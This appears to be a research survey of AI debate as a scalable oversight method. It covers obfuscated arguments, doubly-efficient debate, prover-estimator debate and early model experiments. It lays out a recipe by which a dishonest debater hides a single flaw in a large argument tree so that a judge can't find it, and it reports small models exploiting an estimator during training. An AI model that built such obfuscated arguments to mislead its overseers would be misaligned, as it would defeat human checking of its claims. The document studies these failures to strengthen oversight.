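They give a recipe for building one:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
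2. Find a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50 percent likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that the subclaim would support your answer if everyone accepted it, and that an honest debater might plausibly say it.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
5. Repeat this for the claims you now have to defend.

After many rounds, either Alice happens to be defending something true, or she has collected many useful false claims that Bob has not challenged.

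An argument with a hidden flaw can be constructed exactly in formal logic. Suppose Alice wants to prove a false statement *F*. She picks a statement *A* whose truth neither debater knows, and claims both *A* and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these is false, but Bob can't tell which. She can then split any claim *P* by picking another such statement *B* and claiming both "if *B*, then *P*" and "if that conditional is true, then *P* is true". If *P* is true, both new claims are true. If *P* is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on *B*. However often she repeats this, the tree has exactly one false leaf.

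After ten levels of splitting, the tree has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ leaves. Bob has to choose the flawed branch ten times in a row to reach the false one. If he can't tell the branches apart, his chance is $(1/2)^{10}$, or one in 1,024. Even a little knowledge at each branch would help, but he needs to be right nearly every time to win reliably:

| Bob's chance of choosing the flawed branch at each step | His chance of reaching the flaw after ten steps |
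|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,024 |
| 60% | 1 in 165 |
| 75% | 1 in 18 |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Holding more debates is an inefficient remedy. With random choices, 1,024 debates would find the flaw only about 63 percent of the time because many would end at the same leaves, while a judge who read all 1,024 leaves would always find it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) makes the same point about recursive debates in general. If neither debater knows which subanswer is wrong, Bob has to check every step, which eliminates the efficiency gained by following one path.

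### Factoring RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large primes. Finding the primes is extremely hard, but showing that they exist is easy. Bob, who says that the number has factors, runs a test that can recognise a composite number without factoring it, and he gives a proof that the test is always right.

Alice says that the number has no factors. She picks a number *X* and claims that there is no prime factor below *X* and none above it. At least one claim must be false. If Bob could always say which, he could keep narrowing the range until he found a factor, which would solve the factoring problem. He can accurately say that the first claim is 50 percent likely to be true and that the second must be false if the first is true, but the judge still can't tell from these probabilities which branch to follow.

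Alice can make the same complaint about Bob's proof, saying that it contains a mistake that she can't find because the proof is too long. Each debater now rejects the other's argument without being able to say what is wrong with it.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. Bob could probably convince the judge that mistakes in a proof of this kind are much easier to find than prime factors. Alice's failure to find a mistake would then count as evidence that the proof has none, while Bob's failure to find a factor would not count as evidence that there are no factors. They give the example because it is simple, and think the physics arguments are harder to deal with.

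### Why the judge can't tell the difference

Barnes and Christiano thought it was possible to build false arguments that were indistinguishable from honest ones for every physics question they were studying. They drew argument trees for puzzles about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. In each tree, the early branches gave no sign of which half contained the mistake, and Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find it without examining every node.

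Suppose a judge considers it equally likely that a tree of 1,024 leaves is entirely sound or has one false leaf. If the judge checks a random leaf and finds it correct, the probability that the tree is sound rises from 50 percent to 50.02 percent. After 100 different leaves, all correct, it reaches about 53 percent. The probability rises so little because most paths through the flawed tree look nearly the same as paths through the sound one.

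The judge can't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments by rejecting every long argument that one mistake would ruin, because honest arguments can have the same form. Barnes and Christiano drew two honest trees, and each had around 30 nodes when less than half of it had been expanded. At the leaves, the debaters' largest disagreement was about 100 percent against 96 percent, and a judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident to favour the honest side. A rule strict enough to exclude the obfuscated arguments would probably exclude these trees too.

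The judge also cannot demand that debaters give their real reasons. An experienced physicist may know the answer from a shortcut or a feel for the problem, but still have to construct a long argument for a layperson. The physicist may even be justified in finding Alice's approach suspicious. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics she might find an argument fishy because energy arguments are usually simpler than arguments about forces. In quantum physics, she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like, and a judge is always in that position.

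Debate is also difficult when knowledge comes from patterns in data. An AI system may trust a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. To defend the rule in a debate, the system would have to claim that it worked on both halves of the data, then let the opponent dispute one half. But the debaters will not have kept a record of how well the rule did on every example, so neither can play this debate properly.

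### Small arguments, robust arguments and the class MA

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if choosing branches at random would be enough to find a flaw. An argument meets this standard if it is small enough for the debaters to search, or if it is robust, meaning that its conclusion is right unless the argument contains many flaws.

Fewer debates are needed to expose a flaw when the conclusion can survive some false leaves. If a conclusion supported by 1,024 leaves fails only when at least 100 of them are false, a random path through a tree with that many false leaves has about a 10 percent chance of ending at one. About 22 debates would then expose the flaw about 90 percent of the time. If a single false leaf is enough to make the conclusion fail, reaching the same confidence with random paths takes about 2,360 debates, and each extra level of the tree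 doubles that number.

Debate may still let a judge verify arguments too large for a human to check unaided. But these arguments have to be small compared with the computation used in training, whereas the original hope was that debate would also work for exponentially large ones. Barnes and Christiano think many important decisions depend on arguments that are neither small enough nor robust enough, and that amplification may face the same limit. In amplification, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a tree that includes subquestions the model can't answer.

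They express the limit in terms of complexity classes. If debaters can solve only problems in P, they write, the judge "can only trust conclusions in MA". MA stands for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, provides a proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time. MA is like NP, except that Arthur may flip coins and has a small chance of error. It is contained in PSPACE, and most researchers believe it is much smaller.

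A polynomial-time debater can write out only a polynomial number of steps. If the argument for a conclusion is longer than this, neither side can search it, and the judge has no reason to think that Bob would have found a flaw. If it is short enough, Alice can write it all out and a checker, such as a model trained to imitate a human, can go through it. The comparison includes randomness because the checker may make some errors. In either case, choosing a path cleverly does not expand what the judge can trust.

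This limits what the judge can be sure of in general, but the judge may be surer of particular arguments. If the debaters understand a long argument so well that they would notice a flaw in any branch, Bob's silence is good evidence that the argument is sound, even though he never searched the tree. But the judge has to know that they understand it this well, and Alice will claim the same about her obfuscated argument.

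Barnes and Christiano argue that being confined to MA is a practical problem, though it may sound academic. They say experts are often justified in being 90 percent confident of an answer even when they can't, in a reasonable time, write down an argument that a layperson could check step by step. An AI system with its own concepts may have the same difficulty.

### How strong the evidence is

Anyone can verify without an experiment that each split in the logical construction leaves exactly one false claim. The RSA example depends only on factoring being hard. So obfuscated arguments exist. The experiments instead test whether a debater can easily produce them in ordinary language, on ordinary questions, without making the judge suspicious.

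The evidence on this question is thin. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for the work, which consisted largely of people playing the game, looking for ways to cheat and changing the rules. The researchers and contractors who debated also helped to develop the rules, and in the Bernoulli debate one person played both sides. The team did not report how often judges chose the right answer in either of its two accounts. Barnes said the team had looked over a number of obfuscated arguments and found them convincing, but had not "robustly experimentally shown" that people can produce them at will. The team also had not systematically shown the arguments to other physicists, who might have found the flaws.

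Judges of the later debates had to get five out of five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics problem wrong, so they were attentive but needed the debaters' help. The team had good reason to want debate to succeed and had already fixed several other problems by changing the rules. Their failure to fix this one is therefore some evidence that it is hard to fix, but it does not show that no fix exists, since only a few people worked on it for about a year.

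Experiments with language models have not settled the matter. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, report that none of the earlier language-model debate studies they reviewed had addressed obfuscation. They tested a protocol designed to prevent it, using one-billion-parameter models on reading-comprehension questions. Training failed because the models either exploited weaknesses in the estimator (the model that assigns probabilities to subclaims) or settled on uninformative play. The result provides little evidence about hidden flaws, since models this small may be unable to construct a long argument.

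*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* used much more capable models, but the failure it reported was a critic winning over the judge with long answers. The debates consisted of a mathematical solution, a critique and sometimes a rebuttal, and did not descend through a tree of subclaims. An experiment on obfuscation would need long recursive debates in which the honest model knows the answer and the researchers know where the flaw is. The researchers could then measure how often the honest model finds the flaw.

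Theorists have proposed protocols that require Alice to write out her whole argument, have Bob give probabilities instead of choosing a branch, or exclude arguments that depend on a single detail. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still described the problem as an active area of research.

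## Writing out the whole argument and checking one step

In an obfuscated argument, Bob can't find the flaw because the argument is too long for either debater to search. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) studies arguments short enough to write down in full. Alice writes out every step, Bob points to one he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

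The motivating example is a language model that drafts a contract. A misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right, and checking them takes human judgement. Having lawyers read a whole contract to produce one training example would be far too expensive. Random spot checks are cheaper, but if one line in a million is bad, a lawyer who reads 1,000 lines has a one in a thousand chance of seeing it.

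### What "doubly efficient" means

A debate is doubly efficient if the honest debater needs little more computation than the task itself takes and the judge needs far less, even when the dishonest debater has unlimited computation. Ideally, the number of human judgements should not grow with the length of the task. The 2018 theorem gave the honest debater unlimited computation too, so winning honestly might have required a brute-force search that no real model could perform.

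Formally, Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no", and the protocol gives each of them an honest strategy. For some fixed number *c* above one half and *s* below it, two things must hold:

- If the right answer is yes, an honest Alice wins with probability at least *c*, whatever Bob does.
- If the right answer is no, Alice wins with probability at most *s* against an honest Bob, whatever she does.

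Proving that a protocol meets these conditions also proves, within the model, the 2018 paper's central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

### A transcript that includes human judgements

The task is a program *M* that runs for *T* steps and may be a set of instructions in plain English. In one example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions are to search for studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and analyse what remains. Deciding whether a flaw is clear requires judgement, so at that step the program consults a human-judgement oracle, which answers individual questions and reveals nothing else.

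For the debaters, consulting the box means predicting what a person would say. For the judge, it means asking a real person. The protocol for judgements that never vary is short:

1. Alice writes the full transcript, including her prediction of every human answer.
2. Bob names one entry he says is wrong, and the earlier entries it depends on.
3. The judge reads those entries and checks the step, asking a person at most one question. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

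The circuit debate described earlier used the same trick, but it required someone to write the whole decision as a network of gates. This debate works without any description of how the person thinks.

As with the gates, a false answer always leaves at least one wrong entry in Alice's transcript. Bob can find one by running the program himself, because the first entry where her transcript differs from his must be wrong. If her transcript is correct, Bob loses whichever entry he points to.

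Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove the following bounds. Here ℓ is the length of one question to a person, *K* measures how sensitive the program is to small changes in human opinion, and *O*(1) means a fixed number that doesn't depend on *T*.

| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving, for a program with memory of size *S* | $O(T\log T)$ | $O(S\log T)$ | $O(1)$ |
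| Whole transcript | $O(T\log T)$ | $O(\ell\log T)$ | $O(1)$ |
| Whole transcript, random judgements | $O(K^2T\log T)$ | $O(K^2+\ell\log T)$ | $O(K^2)$ |

### A program of a million steps

Suppose *T* is 1,000,000 and at every step a person must answer a question, which takes a minute. Answering every question would take 16,667 hours, or about eight working years. In the whole-transcript debate, a person spends one minute. Since $\log_2 T$ is about 20, the judge needs 20 bits to locate any entry, and the honest debater does very roughly 20 million basic operations instead of one million. The halving protocol takes 20 rounds, and the judge has to read the program's entire memory in each round.

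During training, only the judge's questions use up human time. After training, the two models still hold the debate, but without a person, and users trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects. (In the 2018 proposal, a trained system could simply state its answer.)

The guarantee depends on the honest debater predicting people almost perfectly. If Alice gets each human answer right with probability 99.9999 percent, and her mistakes are independent, all one million predictions are right only 37 percent of the time. In the other cases, a dishonest Bob who spots a mistake can win by pointing to it, even if the mistake doesn't affect her conclusion. The paper leaves open whether approximately correct predictions could be enough.

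Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate also needs two equally able models, one of them truthful. They show that a judge can sometimes use a single untrusted model instead, for instance if the program's output stays the same whenever at most a fraction *ε* of the human answers are wrong. Random checks are then enough to catch a lie, as with the robust arguments described earlier. In their most efficient protocol of this kind, the number of human judgements grows in proportion to 1/*ε*.

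They also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method works for every program. Bob is most useful when a single wrong answer can change the output, because without him to point it out, the judge would have to check every answer.

### Noise that a liar chooses

The 2018 paper left open how to debate a simulation with random steps. Suppose Alice says a fair coin tossed 1,000 times will come up heads every time, and writes out 1,000 heads as her simulation. Bob can't point to a wrong step, because heads is a normal result for any one toss. Irving and colleagues considered fixing the random numbers in advance as part of the question, but thought real models probably couldn't learn to play the resulting debate, especially for a chaotic system. They also considered letting Bob present a different, equally plausible run, but a dishonest Bob could use this to cast doubt on a fair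 run.

Human judgement raises the same problem, since people disagree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat each human answer as random, as if someone had picked a person from a crowd and asked them. A program's right answer is "yes" if it outputs yes in more than two thirds of runs, and "no" if it does so in less than one third. Their protocol lets Alice state the probabilities but not choose the outcomes. For every step of the program:

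1. Alice states the probability $\hat p$ that the next entry is a yes.
2. Alice asks a separate copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a separate copy of Alice for another. (This is cross-examination in the sense of questioning copies.)
3. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If the result is at most $\hat p$, the entry is a yes.
4. Bob may stop the debate and dispute $\hat p$. The judge then puts the question to many people and compares the share who say yes with Alice's figure.

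If Bob never objects, the last entry decides the debate. Suppose Alice says that 75 percent of people would find a clear flaw in a caffeine study, and the debaters' random numbers are 0.7 and 0.6. They add up to 1.3, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.3. Because 0.3 is below 0.75, the transcript records that the study is flawed. If either number is truly random and independent of the other, the result is random too, so neither debater can steer it alone. To get 1,000 heads, Alice would have to claim that heads is nearly certain on almost every toss, and Bob could dispute the first such claim.

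This protocol solves the problem only for simulations the debaters can run from beginning to end. It needs a round for every step, while the 2018 halving method could settle a deterministic simulation of $2^{100}$ steps with 100 choices.

### The Lipschitz condition

Alice could still shift every probability by an amount too small for the judge to detect, and over a million steps these shifts might change the result. The theorem therefore requires the program to be *K*-Lipschitz. If *O* stands for the real human answers and *O′* for any other set of answers, then for every input *x*

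$$\left|P[M^{O}(x)=1]-P[M^{O'}(x)=1]\right| < K\,\sup_z\left|P[O(z)=1]-P[O'(z)=1]\right|.$$

If the probability of a yes answer changes by at most *δ* for every question *z*, the probability that the program outputs yes changes by less than *Kδ*.

In the conference version of the paper, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) illustrate the condition with statistics about a population. The average answer barely moves when each person's probability of saying yes changes slightly, but whether the number of yeses is odd can change with a single answer. For programs that draw on the answers of a million people, *K* comes out roughly as follows:

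| What the program reports | *K* | $K^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| The answer of one person chosen at random | 1 | 1 |
| The majority view, if each person says yes with probability 90% | 2.5 | 6 |
| The majority view, if opinion is almost evenly split | 800 | 640,000 |
| Whether the number of yeses is odd, if every answer is certain | 1,000,000 | $10^{12}$ |

The protocol saves human time only if *K* is well below $\sqrt T$, which is 1,000 for a million steps. A close vote and a simulation in which small biases build up are both near this limit. An example of such a simulation is a random walk where the question is whether it ends left or right of its starting point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the condition by arguing that a result that changes with tiny errors in measuring opinion isn't very meaningful.

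With random judgements, the theorem guarantees only that the honest side wins at least 60 percent of debates. Taking a majority vote over about 130 debates would raise this guarantee to 99 percent.

The hidden constants also matter. The protocol as published sets $d=\lceil 150K\rceil$ and has the judge collect $192d^2\ln 100$ human answers about a disputed step. Even for $K=1$, that is about 20 million answers, while running the million-step program directly would take at most one million. The debate would save human judgements only for programs longer than about 20 million steps. The judge would also rule against Alice if her 75 percent were off by more than about a sixth of a percentage point. An honest debater would have to simulate about 80 million answers for every step.

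Much of this probably comes from loose bounds in the proof. With $K=1$, an error of 0.1 in every probability moves the final probability by less than 0.1, and about 300 answers are usually enough to tell 75 percent from 85 percent. The theorem also has a computer-checked proof with different constants, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*. The paper recommends that proof over its own in case of doubt.

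### When Alice has to find the solution

So far, both debaters have known which program to run. In the extension to problems with a *witness*, Alice first proposes a solution, and the two then debate whether a program that checks solutions would accept it. If the researcher asks only whether caffeine helps students learn, Alice must produce the research plan and a justification for it. The checking program goes through the justification step by step and then carries out the plan. If no good solution exists, every proposal fails the check, and Bob can show where it fails.

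The work required is nearly the same as before, but the theorem covers only the work done after Alice has the witness. It doesn't limit how long she may need to find one, and if she can't, she will lose even though the right answer is yes. Bob and the judge also see the witness, and *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) shows that an earlier impossibility result about keeping a witness hidden extends to debate.

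### The price of a complete transcript

The protocol saves the judge's time, but the debaters still have to expand the whole argument into steps that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post about the paper, argues that such an expansion should exist for anything an AI system computes and should be at most polynomially longer than the AI's own computation. But a polynomially longer argument can still be enormous. If a computation of *n* steps needs $n^{100}$ human-checkable steps, a ten-step computation needs $10^{100}$. Justifying a rule of thumb learned from training data might also require going through the entire dataset.

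The people checking the step may also be wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that these proofs treat human judgements as defining what is correct. If most people would misjudge a step in the same way, the protocol rewards Alice for predicting the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when human judgement is wrong on some of the questions.

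Recursive debate would avoid writing out most of the argument. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each takes 1,000 human-checkable steps to justify. A complete transcript has a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice writes the original 1,000 steps, Bob disputes one, Alice expands it into 1,000 smaller steps, and Bob picks one of those for the judge to check. Alice writes 2,000 steps in all. With a third level, she would write 3,000 instead of a billion. But Bob has to know which of Alice's steps is false, and he doesn't know this when the argument is obfuscated.

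### Planting a solution in a related problem

The post explores a way for Bob to win without finding the flaw. Suppose Alice says, as in the RSA-2048 example, that none of the ranges she lists contains a prime factor. Bob multiplies two large primes of his own, shows the product to a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate, and asks whether a certain range contains a factor. If the copy says no and one of his primes is in that range, Bob can continue the debate on this question and win by revealing the prime.

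Bob's secret prime is a *trapdoor*, a planted solution that makes the problem easy for him but hard for everyone else. The method requires that Bob can produce such problems and Alice can't tell them from those that come up in the real debate.

Whether Bob can plant a solution depends on small details of the problem. A hash function *h* scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the output. If the problem is to find a *w* for which $h(x,w)$ equals a given *y*, Bob can choose *x* and *w* at random, compute *y*, and hand over *x* and *y*. But if the output has to be one fixed value, he can't plant a solution, because it is hard to find any *x* and *w* that produce that value.

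Another option discussed in the post is to restrict debates to problems that come up about as often as their opposites. Bob could then pick any candidate solution and pose whichever version it solves. But the opposite of an easy problem may be intractable, in which case the debaters would have to solve problems that are beyond them. For example, it is easy to find a path through a network that is shorter than some limit, but finding one that is longer than the limit and never visits the same point twice is NP-hard.

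A commenter asked why the copy of Alice couldn't say that it doesn't know. Under the proposed rules, Bob would then have to go back to Alice's original transcript and guess. The reply was that repeated admissions of ignorance would count against her only if someone could show that the planted problems were about as hard as the real ones. It added that "we don't know how to make this particular protocol go through" and mentioned a better protocol to come. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) has Bob assign probabilities to Alice's subclaims instead of planting trapdoors.

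## Assigning probabilities when no one can find the flaw

A reviewer who finds all of a program's logic in one giant function can be fairly sure it has bugs without being able to point to one. The programmer may not know where they are either. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) use this example in *Prover-Estimator Debate* to explain a protocol they designed with Georgios Piliouras. Bob estimates how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be right, rather than having to say which part is wrong, and Alice has to find a mistake in his estimates.

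Alice is now called the prover and Bob the estimator. Before the first round, Alice answers the question and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small reward, which is larger the more probability Bob gave to her answer. Each round then has five steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or right.
2. She splits the claim into subclaims.
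3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The judge compares Bob's earlier probability for the claim with the one that his new figures imply. Alice gains if the new one differs in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round, which starts from Bob's probability for it.

In the last round, a person decides whether the remaining claim is true. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from that verdict, and Bob loses whatever she gains. The stakes grow by a fixed factor, *ρ*, each round, so the human verdict counts most.

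In earlier protocols, Bob chose the path down the tree, and he lost to an obfuscated argument because he didn't know which path to take. Here Alice chooses the path, so she, rather than Bob, needs to know where a mistake is.

### One software change, two provers

Suppose the question is whether a change to a company's billing program is correct. The debate has one split followed by a human verdict. The stakes are 1 point for the opening answer, 2 for the split and 4 for the verdict, so *ρ* is 2. The protocol draws at random from Bob's probabilities, and the payoffs below are averages over those draws.

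In the first case, the change is correct and Alice says so. Bob lies and puts the probability that it is correct at 20 percent. Alice says this is too low and offers three subclaims: the change passes the existing tests, it reproduces last year's invoices, and a second program written separately gives the same results. The change counts as correct if at least two of these hold, and all three do. Bob can now give honest probabilities for the subclaims or choose ones that fit his first lie.

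| | Bob tells the truth about the subclaims | Bob sticks to his lie |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's probability for each subclaim | 100% | 47% |
| Alice's opening reward | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Her reward for the split | 2 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.6 | 2 × (0.2 − 0.2) = 0 |
| Her reward after the human verdict | 0 | 4 × (1 − 0.47) = 2.1 |
| Total | 1.8 | 2.3 |

Bob can't do better than 47 percent. To keep the main claim at 20 percent, he has to give an 80 percent probability to at least two subclaims failing, so the subclaims' average probability of failing must be at least 53 percent. If he had given the change 100 percent at the start, Alice would have received only 1 point, and lying left him at least 0.8 points worse off than that.

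In the second case, the change is one giant function with a bug in it. Both debaters know that it sometimes produces a wrong invoice, but neither can find the cause. Alice says that the change is correct anyway, and Bob gives that a probability of 0 percent, so she gets nothing for her opening answer. She then divides the function into 20 blocks and says that every block is correct.

Bob says that exactly one of the 20 blocks is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the one. His figures are consistent, because each block then has a 95 percent chance of being right and the whole change has no chance. Alice picks a block and says that 95 percent is too low. In 19 cases out of 20, the block is fine and she gains 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 points. In the other case, the block is faulty and she loses 4 × 0.95 = 3.8 points. On average, splitting the change into blocks therefore earns her nothing, and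 the same would be true if she had said "too high". If she had admitted at the start that the change was faulty, Bob's 0 percent would have earned her a full point.

### The two guarantees

The first guarantee protects an honest Alice. If she knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument is stable (a condition explained below), she receives at least a fixed reward, which is 1 point in the example, whatever Bob does and however much computation he has. If Bob lies, he must at some point either start telling the truth or be judged by the human. By then the stakes have grown enough that Alice gains more than she has lost in total.

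The second guarantee limits a dishonest Alice. For every strategy of hers, Bob has one that keeps her average reward close to the minimum reward multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. If she is right 90 percent of the time, she gets about 0.9 points per question. This guarantee also holds for unstable arguments. Together, the guarantees mean Alice does best by answering almost every question correctly.

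Bob's strategy needs more computation than Alice's, by a factor that grows only polynomially with the length of the question if the number of subclaims per claim is fixed. The proof shows that the number of steps in Bob's strategy is at most proportional to $n\,q\,2^{3q}d^2/\eta^2$, where *n* is the length of the question, *q* the number of subclaims, *d* the number of splits and *η* the allowed error. Each step may run Alice's strategy once.

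The bound is large even for small debates. With three subclaims, one split and a target of 95 percent correct answers, it is about 250 million times *n*, before any constant factor. With 20 subclaims, the factor $2^{3q}$ alone is about $10^{18}$. Bob may need far less in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

### Why Alice can't beat Bob's probabilities

Bob's probabilities don't have to be right. They only have to be wrong in ways that Alice can't exploit.

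Suppose Bob reviews many programs and starts by giving every block a 50 percent chance of being right. Alice has noticed that short blocks are usually fine, so she picks those, says "too low" and profits. Bob can run a copy of Alice to see when she would say this, and raise his probabilities in those cases. Each correction brings his probabilities closer to the truth on average. Since his initial error was limited, he needs only a limited number of corrections before Alice has no profitable pattern left.

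This process pushes Bob's probabilities towards the right answers for subclaims that Alice can answer. Where she can't, he can stay uncertain, because her guesses about the direction of his errors are, as Brown-Cohen and Irving describe them, no better than a coin flip. On average over the questions, her strategy then can't distinguish the real answers from answers drawn at random according to Bob's probabilities.

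The proof turns this idea into an algorithm, but nobody can run it. Each correction compares Bob's figures with the true answers, which could take exponential computation to find. The proof therefore shows that a reasonably small strategy exists for Bob, but not that training will find it.

Bob also needs access to everything Alice knows. When a commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving replied that the theory treats them as the same or similar models with the same heuristics. He added that a much stronger or very different Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

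### Stable arguments

Bob's first lie failed because he couldn't hide it in three subclaims. Suppose Alice had instead defended the correct change by saying, truthfully, that all 20 of its blocks were right. Bob could give each block a 96 percent chance of being right and say that at most one was wrong. The whole change would then have a 20 percent chance of being right, which is consistent with his lie. Alice would get 0.2 points at the start, nothing for the split and 4 × 0.04 = 0.16 after the verdict. Her total of 0.36 is well below the minimum she could count on with the three checks.

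The original condition that rules out such arguments is (*ε*, *ρ*)-stability. An argument satisfies it if changing the probability of every subclaim by less than *ε* changes the probability of the main claim by less than *ρε*. Each subclaim's probability is conditional on the answers to the subclaims before it. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's example, someone who believes each subclaim with 90 percent probability should believe the main claim with about 95 percent. An error of 10 points in each subclaim shrinks to 5 points in the main claim, so *ρ* is one half.

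A later definition drops *ε* as a parameter and allows *ρ* to exceed 1. It requires that, for any *ε* and any pattern of errors, if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the main answer is wrong with probability at most *ρε*. The three billing checks meet this definition with *ρ* = 1.5, because the main answer is wrong only if at least two of them fail at once. The argument from 20 blocks needs *ρ* = 20, because one failure is enough and Bob can spread the failures over all the blocks.

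Any argument is stable in the later sense if *ρ* is large enough, but a large *ρ* makes the minimum reward for honesty very small. If the final verdict is worth 1 point, an honest Alice's minimum reward is $1/\rho^{d+1}$. With ten splits, this is about one in 2,000 for *ρ* = 2 and one in 200 trillion for *ρ* = 20. Training would need an enormous number of debates to detect such a weak signal. With *ρ* = 20, the protocol saves nothing over exploring 20 subclaims at every split, which it was meant to avoid.

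Since the second guarantee holds without stability, a lack of stable arguments limits the protocol's uses but doesn't make lying a better strategy. An Alice who knows the right answer but has only an unstable argument for it may earn almost nothing. Her average reward then falls below the known minimum, so the developers can tell that training has not succeeded. This check requires a well-trained Bob, because a lying Alice might also earn the minimum against a weak one.

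Mathematical proofs are a natural example of what the protocol excludes, because one wrong step can ruin a proof. Developers could require computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use the protocol for claims that rest on many uncertain observations.

### Voting over many pieces of evidence

Some unstable arguments can become stable if several pieces of evidence support every subclaim. This method, which follows John von Neumann's work on error correction, replaces each single piece of evidence with a majority vote.

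Suppose the billing change has 20 blocks, and each block gets one test that is wrong 10 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, all 20 tests are right only 12 percent of the time. With five independent tests per block, the majority is wrong 0.9 percent of the time, and all 20 majorities are right 84 percent of the time. More tests per block would raise that 84 percent further.

In a deeper tree, the construction adds votes at every level, so the evidence needed at the bottom multiplies. Five votes at each of four levels require $5^4 = 625$ pieces of evidence for each original leaf.

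The repair works only if errors in the evidence are independent. Suppose one model wrote all five tests for a block and misreads the specification one time in ten. Each test is still wrong 10 percent of the time, but they are all wrong together, so the majority is also wrong 10 percent of the time. Adding five thousand more tests by the same model would not help. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* works through a case of this kind and adds that a correlation of only 0.01 between errors makes any number of votes worth no more than 100 independent ones.

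The protocol would not reveal whether tests share errors, because the person at the end of the debate judges one claim, and a test looks the same either way. Brown-Cohen and Irving doubt that a judge shown three pieces of evidence could tell whether they are independent, and they leave open how often independent evidence exists in practice. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the problem among its research questions and warns that an AI system could make people overconfident by supplying a lot of evidence that only appears independent.

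### A guarantee about averages

In doubly-efficient debate, the honest side has a strategy that works on each question against any opponent. Prover-estimator debate gives a weaker guarantee when Alice, the prover, is wrong.

The second guarantee concerns Alice's average reward over many questions. Suppose 5 out of 100 software changes contain bugs that neither debater can detect. Bob gives every change a 95 percent chance of being correct, and Alice says that all 100 are correct. She earns 0.95 points for each change, including the five faulty ones, so her average reward matches her share of right answers, as the theorem requires. A user therefore can't tell from her reward on a single question whether to believe that answer.

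Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's. The result describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other chooses the best reply to it. If Alice finds a new way to hide flaws, the probabilities that worked before may stop working. Li and colleagues call this condition technically much weaker than one where honesty is each player's best strategy whatever the other does, and they expect training to be less stable. One practical recommendation is to update Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always trains against something close to his best reply.

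### Barnes's response

Barnes, whose experiments had uncovered the obfuscation problem, praised the technical work in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. But she didn't "think this should be a substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions down. She also found the paper's title, which refers to avoiding obfuscation, a bit misleading.

Her reason was that the protocol doesn't solve the original examples. The difficulty there was to reject obfuscated arguments without also rejecting honest ones that look the same, and the stability condition rejects many honest ones. Barnes noted that it excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right. (She was commenting on the original definition. Under the later one, such arguments are allowed but earn very little.)

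She still hoped that obfuscation might be rare in practice, either because her own recipe for it doesn't work on most questions or because honest debaters can usually find a short, stable argument. The people in her experiments might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. Her other remaining hope was a protocol that can identify when debaters understand an argument well enough to know which branch would contain a flaw, as with the proof of the primality test in the RSA example.

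Irving agreed with her assessment. He said later experiments on debate and similar methods had been too underpowered to detect the problem, and he hoped to build datasets to test for it. Barnes wanted these experiments to use well-trained judges and, like her own, to aim for right answers with very high reliability.

Another commenter suggested that human errors might be systematic. If people tend to rate negative-sounding claims as improbable, Alice can steer the debate towards claims they will misjudge, and Bob loses whether he predicts the truth or the human verdict. Irving called this a big issue and said it would also affect a full search of the tree.

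### Training language models on the protocol

When UK AISI listed prover-estimator debate as a research topic, nobody had tested it empirically. Guan and Hou published the first attempt in June 2026. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that one particular option was correct.

Both debaters started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and were then trained separately. Two stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge. They checked each final claim several times and took a majority vote, although a model is likely to repeat its mistakes when it checks the same claim again.

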